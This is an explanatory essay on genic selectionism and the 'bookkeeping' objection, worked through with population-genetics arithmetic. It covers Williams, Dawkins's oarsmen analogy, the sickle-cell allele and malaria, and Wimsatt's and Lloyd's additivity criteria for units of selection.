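# Genic selection as bookkeeping: the averaging objection to the gene's-eye view, and whether it applies to descriptions of training

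## Gene fitness as an average, and what Williams and Dawkins claimed for it (1963 to 1976)

Natural selection changes a population when its members differ in an inherited trait that affects how many offspring they leave. Population genetics, the mathematical theory of that process, describes the change as a shift in how common the different versions of each gene are. In the 1960s and 1970s, the American biologist George C. Williams and the British biologist Richard Dawkins went further and argued that selection is best understood as selection for or against single genes. Philosophers call this thesis genic selectionism, and it is popularly known as the gene's-eye view.

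Since 1980, critics have argued that even if biologists can write every result of selection as a change in gene frequencies, it doesn't follow that selection acts on genes. Their bookkeeping objection is that gene-level fitness values record the outcome of selection without identifying its causes. Judging this objection takes some arithmetic, because a gene's fitness is always an average, and most of the later argument is about what the average leaves out.

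### How a gene gets a fitness value

A gene's place on a chromosome is its locus, and the alternative forms of the gene that can occupy that place are alleles. Most familiar animals inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent, so they have two alleles at nearly every locus. An animal's pair of alleles at a locus is its genotype there. Two alleles, A and a, make three genotypes: the homozygotes AA and aa, which have two copies of the same allele, and the heterozygote Aa, which has one of each.

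Fitness is expected survival and reproduction, expressed as a number. In the simplest model, each genotype's fitness is the probability that a fertilised egg of that genotype lives long enough to breed. The three probabilities are w_AA, w_Aa and w_aa. The model assumes that all survivors breed equally well, and it ignores luck.

Now let p be the frequency of A among the eggs and sperm, and q = 1 − p the frequency of a. Under random mating, fertilisation works like two blind draws from a well-mixed pool. The chance of drawing A twice is p², the chance of drawing a twice is q², and the chance of one of each is 2pq, since the A may come from either parent. Selection then removes some of each genotype:

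| Genotype | Share of fertilised eggs | Fitness | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | p² | w_AA | p² w_AA / w̄ |
| Aa | 2pq | w_Aa | 2pq w_Aa / w̄ |
| aa | q² | w_aa | q² w_aa / w̄ |

Here w̄ is the mean fitness of the population, p² w_AA + 2pq w_Aa + q² w_aa. Dividing by it makes the survivors' shares add up to one.

To find the new frequency of A, count the alleles in the survivors. All the alleles in an AA survivor are A, and so are half of those in an Aa survivor. The frequency of A in the next generation, p', is therefore

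p' = (p² w_AA + pq w_Aa) / w̄ = p (p w_AA + q w_Aa) / w̄.

The expression in the last bracket is the allelic fitness of A, which LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* and most textbooks call its marginal fitness. Pick a copy of A at random. With probability p its partner is another A, and the two sit in a body with fitness w_AA. With probability q its partner is a, and the body has fitness w_Aa. Averaging over the two possibilities, and doing the same for a, gives

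w_A = p w_AA + q w_Aa

w_a = q w_aa + p w_Aa

p' = p w_A / w̄.

Subtracting p from both sides and substituting w̄ = p w_A + q w_a gives the change in one generation as pq (w_A − w_a) / w̄. So A spreads whenever its average fitness is higher than a's.

Nothing in the derivation restricts the three genotype fitnesses. The result is exact whether the heterozygote's fitness lies between those of the homozygotes, above both or below both. Random mating isn't necessary either. According to lecture notes from Texas Tech University, the equation for the change keeps its form without it, as long as the allelic fitnesses are recalculated. In general, A's fitness is the average of the genotype fitnesses, each weighted by the share of A's copies that occur in that genotype.

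Threespine sticklebacks provide a real example. Those in the sea mostly carry armour plates, while populations that colonised fresh water have repeatedly lost them. LibreTexts reports an experiment in which biologists bred marine fish carrying both a "complete" allele, C, and a "low-plated" allele, L, put the offspring in four freshwater ponds and tracked the genotypes as the fish grew. The juveniles were 55% CC, 23% CL and 22% LL, and the adults were 21%, 53% and 26%. Random mating would have produced about 45% heterozygotes among the juveniles, so the simple weights p and q would be wrong here. A direct count of alleles shows that L rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

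Averaging the genotype fitnesses for each allele gives the same answer. Dividing each genotype's adult share by its juvenile share gives its fitness relative to the population mean: 0.38 for CC, 2.30 for CL and 1.18 for LL. About 66% of the juveniles' L alleles were in LL fish and 34% in CL fish, so the weighted average fitness of L is 1.567. Multiplying this by L's juvenile frequency of 33.5% gives its adult frequency, 52.5%. The average for C is 0.714, which lowers its frequency from 66.5% to 47.5%.

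The agreement was inevitable, because the fitnesses were calculated from the same counts as the frequencies. It confirms the algebra but is not evidence about armour, predators or ponds. No fish had a fitness of 1.567, which is an average over the copies of L in LL fish, with a fitness of 1.18, and in CL fish, with a fitness of 2.30. The difference is larger for C, whose copies did worst in CC fish and best in CL fish, because the heterozygotes were fitter than both homozygotes (heterozygote superiority).

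### Mayr's relativity and Williams's reply

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought that assigning fitnesses to single genes had misled his field. In a 1959 address at Cold Spring Harbor, which The Molecular Ecologist quotes, he complained that early population genetics had treated each gene as an independent unit and evolution as adding beans to a bag and withdrawing them. He called this approach "beanbag genetics." In an interview for Web of Stories, he associated it above all with R. A. Fisher, a founder of population genetics. He said Fisher studied only additive effects, the separate contributions of single genes, and left out the interactions between them.

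In *Animal Species and Evolution* (1963), Mayr called his view the "genetic theory of relativity". He held that no gene has a fixed selective value, because the same allele can be a great advantage on one genetic background and close to lethal on another. He also insisted that selection favours or eliminates the individual as a whole, through its phenotype (its body and behaviour, as distinct from its genes). He recalled that geneticists in the 1960s still thought of the gene as the target of selection.

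Some of this relativity is already in the formula for w_A, which changes with p. But Mayr also had the rest of the genotype in mind, and w_A averages over that too. Suppose that A raises its carriers' chance of survival by ten percentage points if they also have an allele B at another locus, and lowers it by ten points if they don't, and that A and B occur independently. The mean effect of A is then a gain of four points in a population where 70% of animals have B, and a loss of four points where 30% do. Where half have B, the mean effect is zero, even though A makes a large difference to the survival chances of every animal that carries it. Even the genotype fitness w_AA, which looked like a basic quantity in the table above, is therefore an average over animals with B and animals without it.

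Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) is best known for arguing on grounds of parsimony against explanations that appeal to the good of the group. In it, he conceded that it is unrealistic to think of a gene as existing in isolation, but denied that this damages the theory. However dependent a gene may be on others, he wrote, substituting it for an alternative must have "an arithmetic mean effect on fitness in any population". He added that one can treat one allele's advantage over another as a number, do algebra with it and repeat the exercise for every locus. He concluded that adaptation can therefore be attributed to selection acting independently at each locus.

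An allele that occurs in a thousand different bodies does have a mean fitness across them, because any finite collection of numbers has a mean. The conclusion that selection "acts independently" on the allele is harder to accept as it stands. In the example with B, A has a mean effect at every frequency of B, yet selection on A reverses direction when B becomes rare, so "independently" can't mean that the other locus makes no difference. It may only mean that one can calculate A's mean effect separately once the frequency of B is given, which is true but a much weaker claim.

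Williams also thought of the other genes in the population as the main environment in which a gene has to succeed, so a gene's dependence on its companions is no stranger than its dependence on the climate. Dawkins (2018) endorses this view in *Foxes in the Show*, his foreword to a new edition of the book. He argues that each gene in a set that works well together can be selected individually for its compatibility with the others, while they are being selected for their compatibility with it. He therefore calls it a fallacy to infer, as biologists often do, that the genes must be selected as a set.

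Williams also had a separate reason for favouring genes, which is that they can last longer than genotypes. Socrates may have left many children, but his genotype died with him. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, passes on only half of a parent's genotype to each child, and recombination shuffles the pieces. A particular combination of thousands of alleles occurs once and then disappears, so selection can't make it more common over many generations. A short enough stretch of chromosome can survive in many copies, and this is what Williams meant by a gene. Dawkins later built his concept of a replicator on the same idea. I think this argument from permanence is the better of the two if the question is what selection accumulates over time. It leaves open what selection acts on in any one generation, which was Mayr's concern.

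### Dawkins's oarsmen

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins explained the averaging with an analogy to rowing. A coach has a pool of oarsmen who compete for the seats in a boat. He can't measure their individual ability, because only whole crews win or lose races. So he forms random crews, races them, then reshuffles and races them again. A good oarsman will often lose because of weak crewmates or bad wind. Over enough races, though, he will be in the winning boat more often than a weaker rival for his seat. The boat stands for a body, the seats stand for loci, and the rivals for a seat stand for alleles.

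The coach has to reshuffle the crews because, if the same eight men always rowed together, he could not use the results to separate a strong oarsman's effect from that of his crew. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes in the same way, so each allele occurs with a wide sample of other genes. The analogy also fairly answers the claim that selection needs a simple correspondence between single genes and parts of the body, since the coach can pick oarsmen without a theory of what each man contributes to the stroke.

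So far the analogy suggests that each man has a fixed ability, which the averaging gradually reveals. Dawkins dropped that assumption later in the book, where some of the oarsmen speak only English and others only German. Neither group rows better, but a crew has to communicate, so mixed crews tend to lose. If most of the pool speaks English, a German speaker will usually weaken his crew and have a poor record, though the same man would have a good record in a pool that mostly speaks German. The coach knows nothing about language and keeps picking the men with the best records, and he ends up with a crew of all English speakers or all German speakers.

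The equations of the previous section reproduce this result if the boat has only two seats, representing the two places for an allele at one locus, and the mixed crew represents the heterozygote. The Texas Tech notes give suitable fitnesses of 1 for AA, 0.2 for Aa and 0.9 for aa. With these fitnesses, a pure A crew is slightly better than a pure a crew, whereas Dawkins treated the two languages as equal, but the logic is the same.

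| | A starts at 60% | A starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of A | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Fitness of a | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Mean fitness | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| A in the next generation | 68% | about 36% |

Each genotype has the same fitness in both columns. The columns differ in how likely a copy of A is to be paired with another A, and that determines which allele has the higher average fitness. The tipping point is an A frequency of about 47%. A population that starts below it loses A and settles at a mean fitness of 0.9, although a population with only A would have a mean fitness of 1.

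Dawkins concluded from the second version of the story that the coach is choosing individual men for their tendency to win, even though he seems to be choosing whole language groups. That tendency depends on who else is in the pool. Someone who shared Mayr's view could say of the same races that a German's bad record in an English pool measures a mismatch between him and his crew, and that the mismatch lost the races. The two would agree on every result, every man's record and even next week's line-up.

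### Prediction, causation and explanation

A disagreement like this can persist even when both sides agree on all the numbers, so it helps to separate three claims that genic selectionists have often made together.

One claim is that gene-level models predict correctly. The algebra guarantees this for a single generation. Over many generations, a gene-level model predicts well if it includes a rule for how the average fitnesses change, and that rule comes from facts about genotypes. In the left-hand column of the table, A reaches 68% after one generation. Applying the same allelic fitnesses (0.68 and 0.48) again would give a forecast of 75% for the next generation. The correct figure is 79%, because the averages have to be recalculated at the new frequency, which requires the genotype fitnesses.

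A causal claim is stronger, because it requires that the difference in allelic fitness makes the frequencies change, or at least identifies what does. Successful prediction can't establish this by itself. A falling barometer reliably predicts a storm but doesn't help cause it. Context dependence doesn't refute the causal claim by itself either, since many causes have effects that vary with the circumstances, as when fertiliser helps some crops and kills others.

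Another claim is that the gene's-eye view gives the best explanations. How good an explanation is depends partly on what one wants to know. Someone might think that descriptions in terms of genes and of organisms are equally accurate, yet prefer the gene description because it covers more cases or makes the evolution of adaptations easier to understand. Someone else could hold that genes are real causes in every case of selection, but that describing organisms is usually more illuminating.

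Williams's remark about the arithmetic mean supports the claim about prediction. His conclusion that selection acts independently at each locus sounds like a claim about causes, which the arithmetic doesn't establish. Dawkins similarly conflates the two claims in his foreword, where he offers the remark as a sufficient answer to critics who ask how a gene can be "the unit of natural selection" when most genes affect many traits and most traits depend on many genes. The remark would fully answer a doubt about whether gene-level calculations give correct results, but most of these critics, Mayr included, were asking what selection acts on.

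The phrase "unit of selection" also has several meanings. The 2024 revision of *Units and Levels of Selection* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) separates four questions: which entities selection acts on directly, which get copied, which acquire adaptations, and which ultimately benefit. A biologist who says "the gene" when asked what gets copied need not disagree with one who says "the organism" when asked what selection acts on.

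## The sickle-cell allele as the test case (1949 to the present)

Much of the later dispute concerns the human allele that causes sickle-cell anaemia. Inheriting it from both parents is often fatal, but inheriting it from only one protects against malaria. Its average fitness therefore depends on how often people inherit two copies, and researchers have studied the illness and deaths involved closely enough to roughly estimate that average.

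### One changed amino acid

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, contains two α-globin and two β-globin chains. In the normal β-globin allele, A, the DNA letters GAG code for the chain's sixth amino acid, glutamic acid. In the sickle allele, S, those letters are GTG, which codes for valine. When haemoglobin with this change releases its oxygen, the molecules can link into stiff fibres that bend the cell into a sickle shape.

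People with two copies of the sickle-cell allele (SS) have sickle-cell anaemia. Their red cells break down faster than the body can replace them, and their spleens stop working properly, which leaves them prone to infections. Many die before they are old enough to have children. People with one copy (AS) have sickle-cell trait. They make both kinds of haemoglobin and rarely have symptoms.

The parasite *Plasmodium falciparum*, which causes the deadliest form of malaria, multiplies inside red cells. According to *Sickle Cell Anaemia and Malaria*, AS people do catch malaria, but they tend to have fewer infected cells. They also develop the two most dangerous forms, cerebral malaria and severe malarial anaemia, less often, and they very rarely die of the disease. The reason is still uncertain. *Impact of Sickle Cell Hemoglobin Genotypes on Clinical Outcomes* lists possible mechanisms, including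 faster removal of infected cells by the immune system and poor growth of the parasite when oxygen is low. This protection has no benefit for people who live where there is no malaria.

### Haldane's suggestion and Allison's evidence

By the late 1940s geneticists knew that people needed two copies of S to have the anaemia. Surveys had found the trait in 7–8% of African Americans, according to *Background for the Article by A. C. Allison (1954)*, teaching notes from the University of Delaware. The allele looked far too common, because selection against SS should have made it rare long before, unless something favoured it in AS people.

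In 1949 J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, suggested a link between malaria and thalassaemia, a group of inherited anaemias in which the body makes too little of one of the globin chains. He pointed out that the heterozygotes' red cells were smaller than normal and survived better in dilute solutions, and he thought it conceivable that they also resisted the malaria parasite. He often gets the credit for connecting S with malaria, although his 1949 suggestion was not about S.

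For S itself, a British medical officer in Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia) had already reported in 1946 that people whose cells sickled had malaria parasites in their blood less often than others. The physician Anthony Allison then tested the idea in two ways in *Protection Afforded by Sickle-cell Trait Against Subtertian Malarial Infection* (1954). He first surveyed Ugandans and found fewer infections among those with the trait. Different exposure to mosquitoes could have produced that result, but not the result of his second test, in which he deliberately infected adult volunteers. *Biochemical and immunological mechanisms by which sickle cell trait protects against malaria* recounts that the volunteers with the trait had fewer parasites and less illness. Neither test counted deaths, which are needed to calculate a fitness value.

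Hedrick (2012), in *Resistance to malaria in humans*, shows how to estimate fitness from data on illness, using a large study in the Gambia. Of 619 children with severe malaria, only seven had the trait, compared with 66 of 510 children who came to clinics with mild illness. He calculates an odds ratio of 0.082, so the odds of having the trait were about one-twelfth as high among the severe cases. He then multiplies the share of the risk that the trait removes, 1 − 0.082, by the death rate from malaria. If that rate is 10%, the trait improves survival by about nine percentage points. The trait prevents more than 90% of severe malaria in this estimate, but the survival advantage is much smaller because most AA children survive malaria too. A death rate of 7%, which an earlier author suggested, would reduce the advantage to about six points.

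Other estimates also show protection, but they vary in size. *Recent Insights into the Population Genetics and Dynamics of the Inherited Disorders of Hemoglobin* reports 60–80% protection against severe complications in East Africa. The trait seems to protect less against mild disease. A case-control comparison in *Quantitative trait locus analysis of parasite density* gave an odds ratio of 0.15 for severe malaria and 0.50 for uncomplicated malaria.

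The evidence on SS mortality is less direct. For Burkina Faso, Hedrick uses a fitness of 0.11 for SS and 0.98 for AS. The SS figure comes from the shortfall of SS people relative to the number expected under random mating. That shortfall includes deaths from every cause and can't be used to tell the causes apart. A study on the Kenyan coast found no evidence for doctors' long-held assumption that malaria accounted for part of the very high mortality of SS babies in Africa.

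### Why both alleles persist

When the heterozygote is fittest, selection can keep both alleles in a population indefinitely. Let q be the frequency of S and p = 1 − q the frequency of A. Measure every fitness against that of AS, so that w_AS = 1, w_AA = 1 − s and w_SS = 1 − t. Here s is the loss from malaria and t the loss from anaemia. With random mating, the earlier formulas for allelic fitness reduce to

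w_A = 1 − sp

w_S = 1 − tq.

The frequencies stop changing when these are equal. That requires sp = tq, which gives an equilibrium frequency for S of

q̂ = s / (s + t).

The equilibrium is stable. The difference in allelic fitness is w_S − w_A = (s + t)(q̂ − q), so S spreads when its frequency q is below q̂ and declines when q is above q̂. Each generation, the gap between q and q̂ shrinks by a fraction pq(s + t)/w̄, where w̄ is the mean fitness. This fraction never exceeds one, so the population approaches q̂ without overshooting.

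Suppose the fitnesses are 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS. Then s = 0.1 and t = 0.8, and the equilibrium frequency of S is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Hedrick's fitnesses for Burkina Faso are similar and give an equilibrium of 0.12.

| Frequency of S | Share of S copies in SS children at conception | Fitness of S | Fitness of A | S in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.992 | 0.901 | 0.011 |
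| 1/9 | 11% | 0.911 | 0.911 | 1/9 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.259 |

The fitnesses of AA, AS and SS are the same in every row. S does very well when it is rare, because 99% of its copies are then in AS children. It does badly at 30%, because almost a third of its copies are then in SS children, who will probably die of anaemia. Frequency had the opposite effect among Dawkins's oarsmen, where a German speaker did better as German speakers became more common.

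When the frequency of S is 1/9, the allele frequencies stay constant, even though people still die of malaria and anaemia. Suppose that all AS children survive. Of 8,100 conceptions, on average 6,400 are AA, 1,600 are AS and 100 are SS. Malaria kills 640 of the AA children and anaemia kills 80 of the SS children. These deaths remove 1,280 of the 14,400 copies of A and 160 of the 1,800 copies of S, or 8.9% of each.

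Both alleles would also have a fitness of 0.911 if an accident had killed 8.9% of the children regardless of genotype. Someone who knew only the two averages could not tell that accident from a population in which the chance of survival ranges from 20% to 100% depending on genotype. Sober and Lewontin rely on this when they argue that averaged fitness is not a cause. A genic selectionist can reply that a gene-level description can include both of S's fitness values, 1 when its partner is A and 0.2 when its partner is S. That reply gives up Williams's view that a single number per allele is sufficient.

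### Other alleles and the parasite

S can also be paired with a third β-globin allele, C, which occurs in West Africa and protects against malaria without causing serious anaemia. In Hedrick's figures for Burkina Faso, CC people have the highest fitness, 1, while people with one S and one C have a fitness of 0.5. When A and S are at their equilibrium, these figures give a rare C allele an average fitness of about 0.887, compared with 0.875 for the population. C can therefore spread, so the equilibrium is stable only while C is absent. Hedrick's model predicts that C would replace both other alleles after about 5,000 years.

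The protection that sickle-cell trait gives against malaria also depends on genes on other chromosomes. Most people have two α-globin genes on each copy of chromosome 16. In α⁺-thalassaemia a deletion has removed one of them, which by itself gives some protection. In 2005 Williams and colleagues reported that Kenyans who inherited both this condition and sickle-cell trait lacked the protection that either gives alone. Geneticists call it epistasis when an allele's effect depends on the genotype at another locus. This epistasis is negative because the combination protects less than the separate effects would suggest.

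Hedrick converted the Kenyan death rates into relative fitnesses:

| Chromosomes with the α-globin deletion | Fitness of AA | Fitness of AS | Effect of one S allele |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 1 | +0.45 |
| One | 0.68 | 0.91 | +0.23 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.15 |

SS has a fitness of zero in all three rows. Whether a single S allele helps or harms depends on another gene, which is what Mayr meant by the relativity of selective values. By these figures, if S is rare and the two loci combine at random, S can spread only while the deletion's frequency is below about 79%.

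Even below that level, the outcome depends on the population's starting allele frequencies. Hedrick ran the model with S starting at 1%. When the deletion began at a frequency of 0.55, both loci kept both alleles and the deletion settled at 0.272. When it began at 0.65, S first increased, but the deletion also spread until everyone had it, and S disappeared.

The fitnesses in the table are rough. A value of 0.55 for AA implies much heavier mortality from malaria than the 0.86 that Hedrick uses for Burkina Faso. The loss of protection is better supported, since a study in Ghana also found it. *Negative epistasis between α⁺ thalassaemia and sickle cell trait* (Penman, Habib and colleagues, 2011) uses it to explain why S has become established in some South Asian populations but not others. The paper's model shows that very common α⁺-thalassaemia could have kept S out, although past migration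 and mutation may also have contributed.

How much S protects against malaria also depends on the parasite's genes. Band, Leffler and colleagues (2021), in *Malaria protection due to sickle haemoglobin depends on parasite genotype*, compared the DNA of Gambian and Kenyan children who had severe malaria with the DNA of the parasites infecting them. They found three regions of the parasite genome where certain alleles were much more common when the infected child had S. To measure protection, they compared the sick children with the general population. S reduced the risk of severe malaria by about 99% when the parasite lacked all three of these alleles. When the parasite had all three, the relative risk was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 1.30, so S may have given no protection.

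Only 49 of the sick children had S, and many of them were also in the sample in which the researchers first noticed the pattern. Band and colleagues therefore advise caution about the exact figures, but they are confident that protection depends on the parasite's genotype. Because these parasite alleles are common in parts of Africa and rare elsewhere, the same human genotype may have quite different fitnesses in two places where malaria is equally frequent. Parasites also evolve, so the fitnesses in the worked example, 0.9 for AA and 1 for AS, could change over time.

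### How slowly S declines without malaria

Judging by the arithmetic, the eradication of malaria in Mediterranean countries has so far had little effect on the frequency of S there. People sometimes assume, though, that S disappears soon after malaria does. *Sickle Cell Disease in the Post Genomic Era*, for instance, attributes part of the low frequency of S in these countries to the eradication of malaria.

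Suppose that SS is lethal and that AA and AS are equally fit. The fitness of S is then 1 − q and the mean fitness is 1 − q², so the frequency in the next generation is

q' = q(1 − q) / (1 − q²) = q / (1 + q).

Inverting both sides gives 1/q' = 1/q + 1. A frequency of 1/10 therefore becomes 1/11, then 1/12, and reaches 1/20 after ten generations. That halving takes about 250 years if a generation lasts 25 years, and the next takes twice as long. If SS has a fitness of 0.2 instead of zero, the first halving takes about 13 generations.

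The decline is slow because selection acts against S only in SS people. At a frequency of 0.10, nine out of ten copies are in AS people, whom S no longer helps or harms, and this share rises as S gets rarer. Mediterranean countries eliminated malaria around the middle of the twentieth century, roughly three generations ago. In that time a frequency of 0.10 would have fallen only to about 0.077. *Evolutionary history of sickle-cell mutation* instead attributes the rarity of S there to the very high frequency of α⁺-thalassaemia.

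### How common heterozygote superiority is

Biologists have confirmed few other cases of heterozygote advantage, though the sickle-cell case is so well known that it can seem typical. Gemmell and Slate (2006), in *Heterozygote Advantage for Fecundity*, wrote that the known examples all involved resistance to disease. They added five mutations in domestic sheep. One copy of any of these makes a ewe release more eggs and have larger litters, while two copies impair the development of her eggs.

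Cases of heterozygote advantage are hard to count because other kinds of selection can look similar. Inbreeding, for example, makes animals and plants more homozygous and often less fit. Charlesworth and Willis (2009) explain that the loss of fitness could occur because heterozygotes are superior at many loci, or because inbreeding pairs up harmful alleles whose effects are weaker in a single copy.

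Heterozygote superiority also does not easily explain loci with many alleles. Lewontin, Ginzburg and Tuljapurkar (1978), in *Heterosis as an Explanation for Large Amounts of Genic Polymorphism*, examined sets of fitnesses in which every heterozygote was fitter than every homozygote. Almost none of these sets could maintain more than six or seven alleles, yet some immune genes have over 100. Siljestam and Rueffler (2024), in *Heterozygote advantage can explain the extraordinary diversity of immune genes*, argue that it can produce such diversity, using a model in which the alleles themselves evolve. The question therefore remains open for those genes.

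If genic selectionism is a claim about every case of natural selection, its defenders have to account for S, however unusual it is. But critics can't assume that most selection resembles the case of S. When one copy of an allele is better than none and two are better still, its average fitness is higher than its rival's at every frequency, and the average leaves out much less.

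## Wimsatt's additivity criterion for units of selection (1980 to 1994, with later revisions)

William Wimsatt, an American philosopher of biology, proposed deciding what selection acts on by measuring how much an allele's average fitness leaves out. Roughly, single genes are the units of selection when their separate contributions account for the differences in fitness, and something larger is a unit when they don't. His criterion turned the dispute into a question with a numerical answer, though the sickle-cell allele is an awkward case for it.

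### "Genetic bookkeeping"

Wimsatt introduced the bookkeeping metaphor in *Reductionistic Research Strategies and Their Biases in the Units of Selection Controversy* (1980). He argued that models that assign fitnesses to single alleles give us "genetic bookkeeping" and not a theory of evolutionary change. Such a model can record that an allele's frequency fell from 30% to 26%, but it can't explain why. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and her coauthors later made the related point that an allele-level model depends on information imported from the genotype level.

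Part of Wimsatt's case was about computation. One locus with two alleles has three genotypes, and n such loci have 3ⁿ, so ten loci have 59,049 genotypes and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Each genotype could have its own fitness. A biologist who tracks only allele frequencies needs twenty numbers for twenty loci. Wimsatt argued that single-locus models can use so few numbers only by making simplifying assumptions, such as that alleles at different loci combine at random.

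The biologists Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight described the conditions for such a simplification in a 1998 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection*. If a population is very large and its genes occur in all combinations in proportion to their frequencies, an allele's average effect captures its contribution to evolution for one generation. This also holds in later generations if associations between the loci under selection are negligible. They thought that real populations depart from these conditions enough for gene interactions to matter.

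Wimsatt also listed biases he associated with reductionist research. According to *Reductionist research strategies and their biases*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, one of them is to treat fitness as a property of a phenotype, or even of genes, when it is a property of phenotype and environment together.

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the geneticist Richard Lewontin rejected the computational part of the argument but kept the bookkeeping charge, which they developed into a full argument in 1982. The difficulty of a calculation is poor evidence about causes. If alleles cause evolutionary change, they do so whether or not anyone can handle 3.5 billion genotypes, and a faster computer would not turn a record of evolutionary change into an explanation of it.

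### A definition that compares levels

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) had stated the principles of natural selection generally enough to apply to genes, organisms, populations, species or even ecosystems. Entities of any kind can evolve by selection if they vary, the variants differ in fitness, and fitness is heritable.

Wimsatt objected that Lewontin's three conditions pick out things composed of units of selection as well as the units themselves. Suppose that fast deer have a 90% chance of surviving the year and slow deer a 60% chance, whatever herd they belong to. A herd in which 80% of the deer are fast will lose 16% of its members, and one in which 20% are fast will lose 34%. If new herds resemble the herds they split from, herds satisfy all three conditions. But the mostly fast herd is, in Williams's phrase, a herd of fleet deer and not a fleet herd, because belonging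 to it makes no difference to any deer's chance of survival.

To exclude such cases, Wimsatt (1981), in *Units of Selection and the Structure of the Multi-Level Genome*, defined units of selection as entities that show "heritable context-independent variance in fitness" at their own level that does not already appear as such variance at any lower level. Variance is context-independent if an entity makes the same difference to fitness wherever it occurs. The deer meet this condition, so the herds add no further variance of this kind and are not units. If a slow deer were safer among fast companions, its fitness would depend on its context, and the herd might then be a unit.

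Geneticists call context-independent variance additive because separate contributions add up to it. *Additivity and the Units of Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 1992) summarises Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" as the claim that the rate of evolutionary change is proportional to the additive variance in fitness at that time. Evolution continues until no additive variance is left. Parents pass on alleles singly, so a child doesn't inherit whatever advantage came from a particular pair. Wimsatt concluded that additive variance is what makes fitness heritable, as Lewontin's third condition requires.

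Lloyd revised the definition in *Evaluation of Evidence in Group Selection Debates* (1986) and then in her book *The Structure and Confirmation of Evolutionary Theory* (1988). In the paper, she listed the levels to compare, from gene, genotype and genome up to population and species. A type of entity is a unit of selection if some specific component of fitness, such as survival to adulthood, has an additive component of variance among all entities at its level, and if that component of variance is not additive at any lower level. She pointed out that several levels can qualify at once. For example, selection might act on alleles through one part of the variance and on groups through another.

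Under this definition, whether the gene is a unit of selection depends on how much of the variation in fitness is additive. Wimsatt once believed that most population geneticists thought most of it was additive, and in 1980 he attributed that opinion to the geneticist James Crow. He admitted the mistake in a footnote to the 1981 paper and thanked Crow for the correction. The true share is hard to determine because geneticists estimate the components of variance by comparing relatives, and half-siblings share only a sixteenth of the variance from interactions between pairs of loci.

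### Splitting the variance for the sickle-cell allele

The sickle-cell fitnesses used earlier, 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS, show how the split works. We can plot fitness against the number of S alleles (0, 1 or 2) and fit a straight line, weighting each genotype by its frequency among fertilised eggs. The variance in fitness that the line explains is the additive variance, V_A. The rest is the dominance variance, V_D, which comes from how the two alleles at one locus combine. With more than one locus, epistasis adds a third part, the epistatic variance.

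Under random mating, the slope of the line is simply the difference in allelic fitness, w_S − w_A. If p and q are again the frequencies of A and S,

V_A = 2pq (w_S − w_A)²

V_D = (2pq d)².

Here d is the amount by which the heterozygote's fitness exceeds the midpoint between the two homozygotes' fitnesses. The midpoint of 0.9 and 0.2 is 0.55, so d is 0.45.

| Frequency of S | w_S − w_A | V_A | V_D | Additive share |
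|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.091 | 0.00016 | 0.00008 | 67% |
| 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 0.0079 | 0% |
| 0.3 | −0.17 | 0.0121 | 0.0357 | 25% |

In the first row, nearly everyone is AA or AS, so a line can pass close to the points for those two genotypes. It slopes upwards because AS people are fitter than AA people. Extended to SS, the line predicts a fitness of about 1.08, but the actual fitness is 0.2. SS children make up one conception in 10,000, yet that error accounts for nearly all the dominance variance. At a frequency of 0.001 they are rarer, and the additive share rises to 96%. At a frequency of 1/9, the best-fitting line is flat.

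The numbers also show why Fisher's theorem uses V_A and not the total variance. When the frequency of S is 0.3, mean fitness is 0.879. Dividing V_A by mean fitness predicts that mean fitness will rise by 0.014 in the next generation, and it actually rises by 0.012. Using the total variance instead would predict a rise of 0.054. The total variance is more than thirty times as large when the frequency of S is 1/9 as when it is 0.01, but at 1/9 mean fitness does not change. This result fits a 1924 formulation by Haldane, given in the lecture slides *Lecture 17 1 locus models* (2016), that an allele spreads if mean fitness rises with its frequency. Mean fitness is highest when the frequency of S is 1/9, so selection does not move the frequency in either direction.

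### A verdict that changes with allele frequency

By Wimsatt's criterion, alleles account for most of the variation in fitness when the frequency of S is 1%, a quarter of it at 30%, and none of it at 1/9, even though the genotype fitnesses are the same in all three populations. A population that moved from 30% towards 1/9 would gradually lose its allelic units of selection without any change in haemoglobin, parasites or medicine.

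A defender of the criterion can accept that an entity may be a unit at one time and not at another. The biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote in 1988 that whether a possible unit is functioning as one "at any moment" is a matter for empirical investigation. But the criterion then identifies what is currently changing the allele frequencies, whereas Mayr asked what selection acts on. Selection still acts at the equilibrium, where children die of malaria although the frequencies are stable.

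A further difficulty is that fitness at the equilibrium varies a good deal but isn't heritable at all. The children of AA parents, AS parents and those SS parents who survive to reproduce all have a mean fitness of 0.911. If one keeps Wimsatt's word "heritable", neither the allele nor the genotype is a unit, and selection that kills 8.9% of all children has no unit at this locus. Lloyd's wording omits "heritable". One can then say that the genotype is the unit, since genotypes differ in fitness there and alleles on average don't. But the argument from heritability, which was the main reason for caring about additive variance, no longer supports that verdict.

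Sarkar (1994), in *The Selection of Alleles and the Additivity of Variance*, raised a different objection, the most damaging one to Lloyd's version. He argued that in almost all models of selection, the criterion rules out the possibility that genes are sometimes not the unit. The formula for V_A shows how this could happen. Lloyd's definition requires only some additive component, and as long as both alleles are present, V_A is positive unless the two allelic fitnesses are exactly equal. The sickle-cell allele therefore fails to be a unit only at a frequency of exactly 1/9, which a real population will reach only by chance. At 0.11, it still counts as a unit, even though the additive share is about 0.003%.

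Critics of genic selection most wanted to deny that the gene is the unit of selection in cases of heterozygote superiority, so a criterion that lets them do so only at a single point is not much use to them. Lloyd could require that most of the variance be additive, or more than some chosen share, but the threshold would be arbitrary and populations would move across it.

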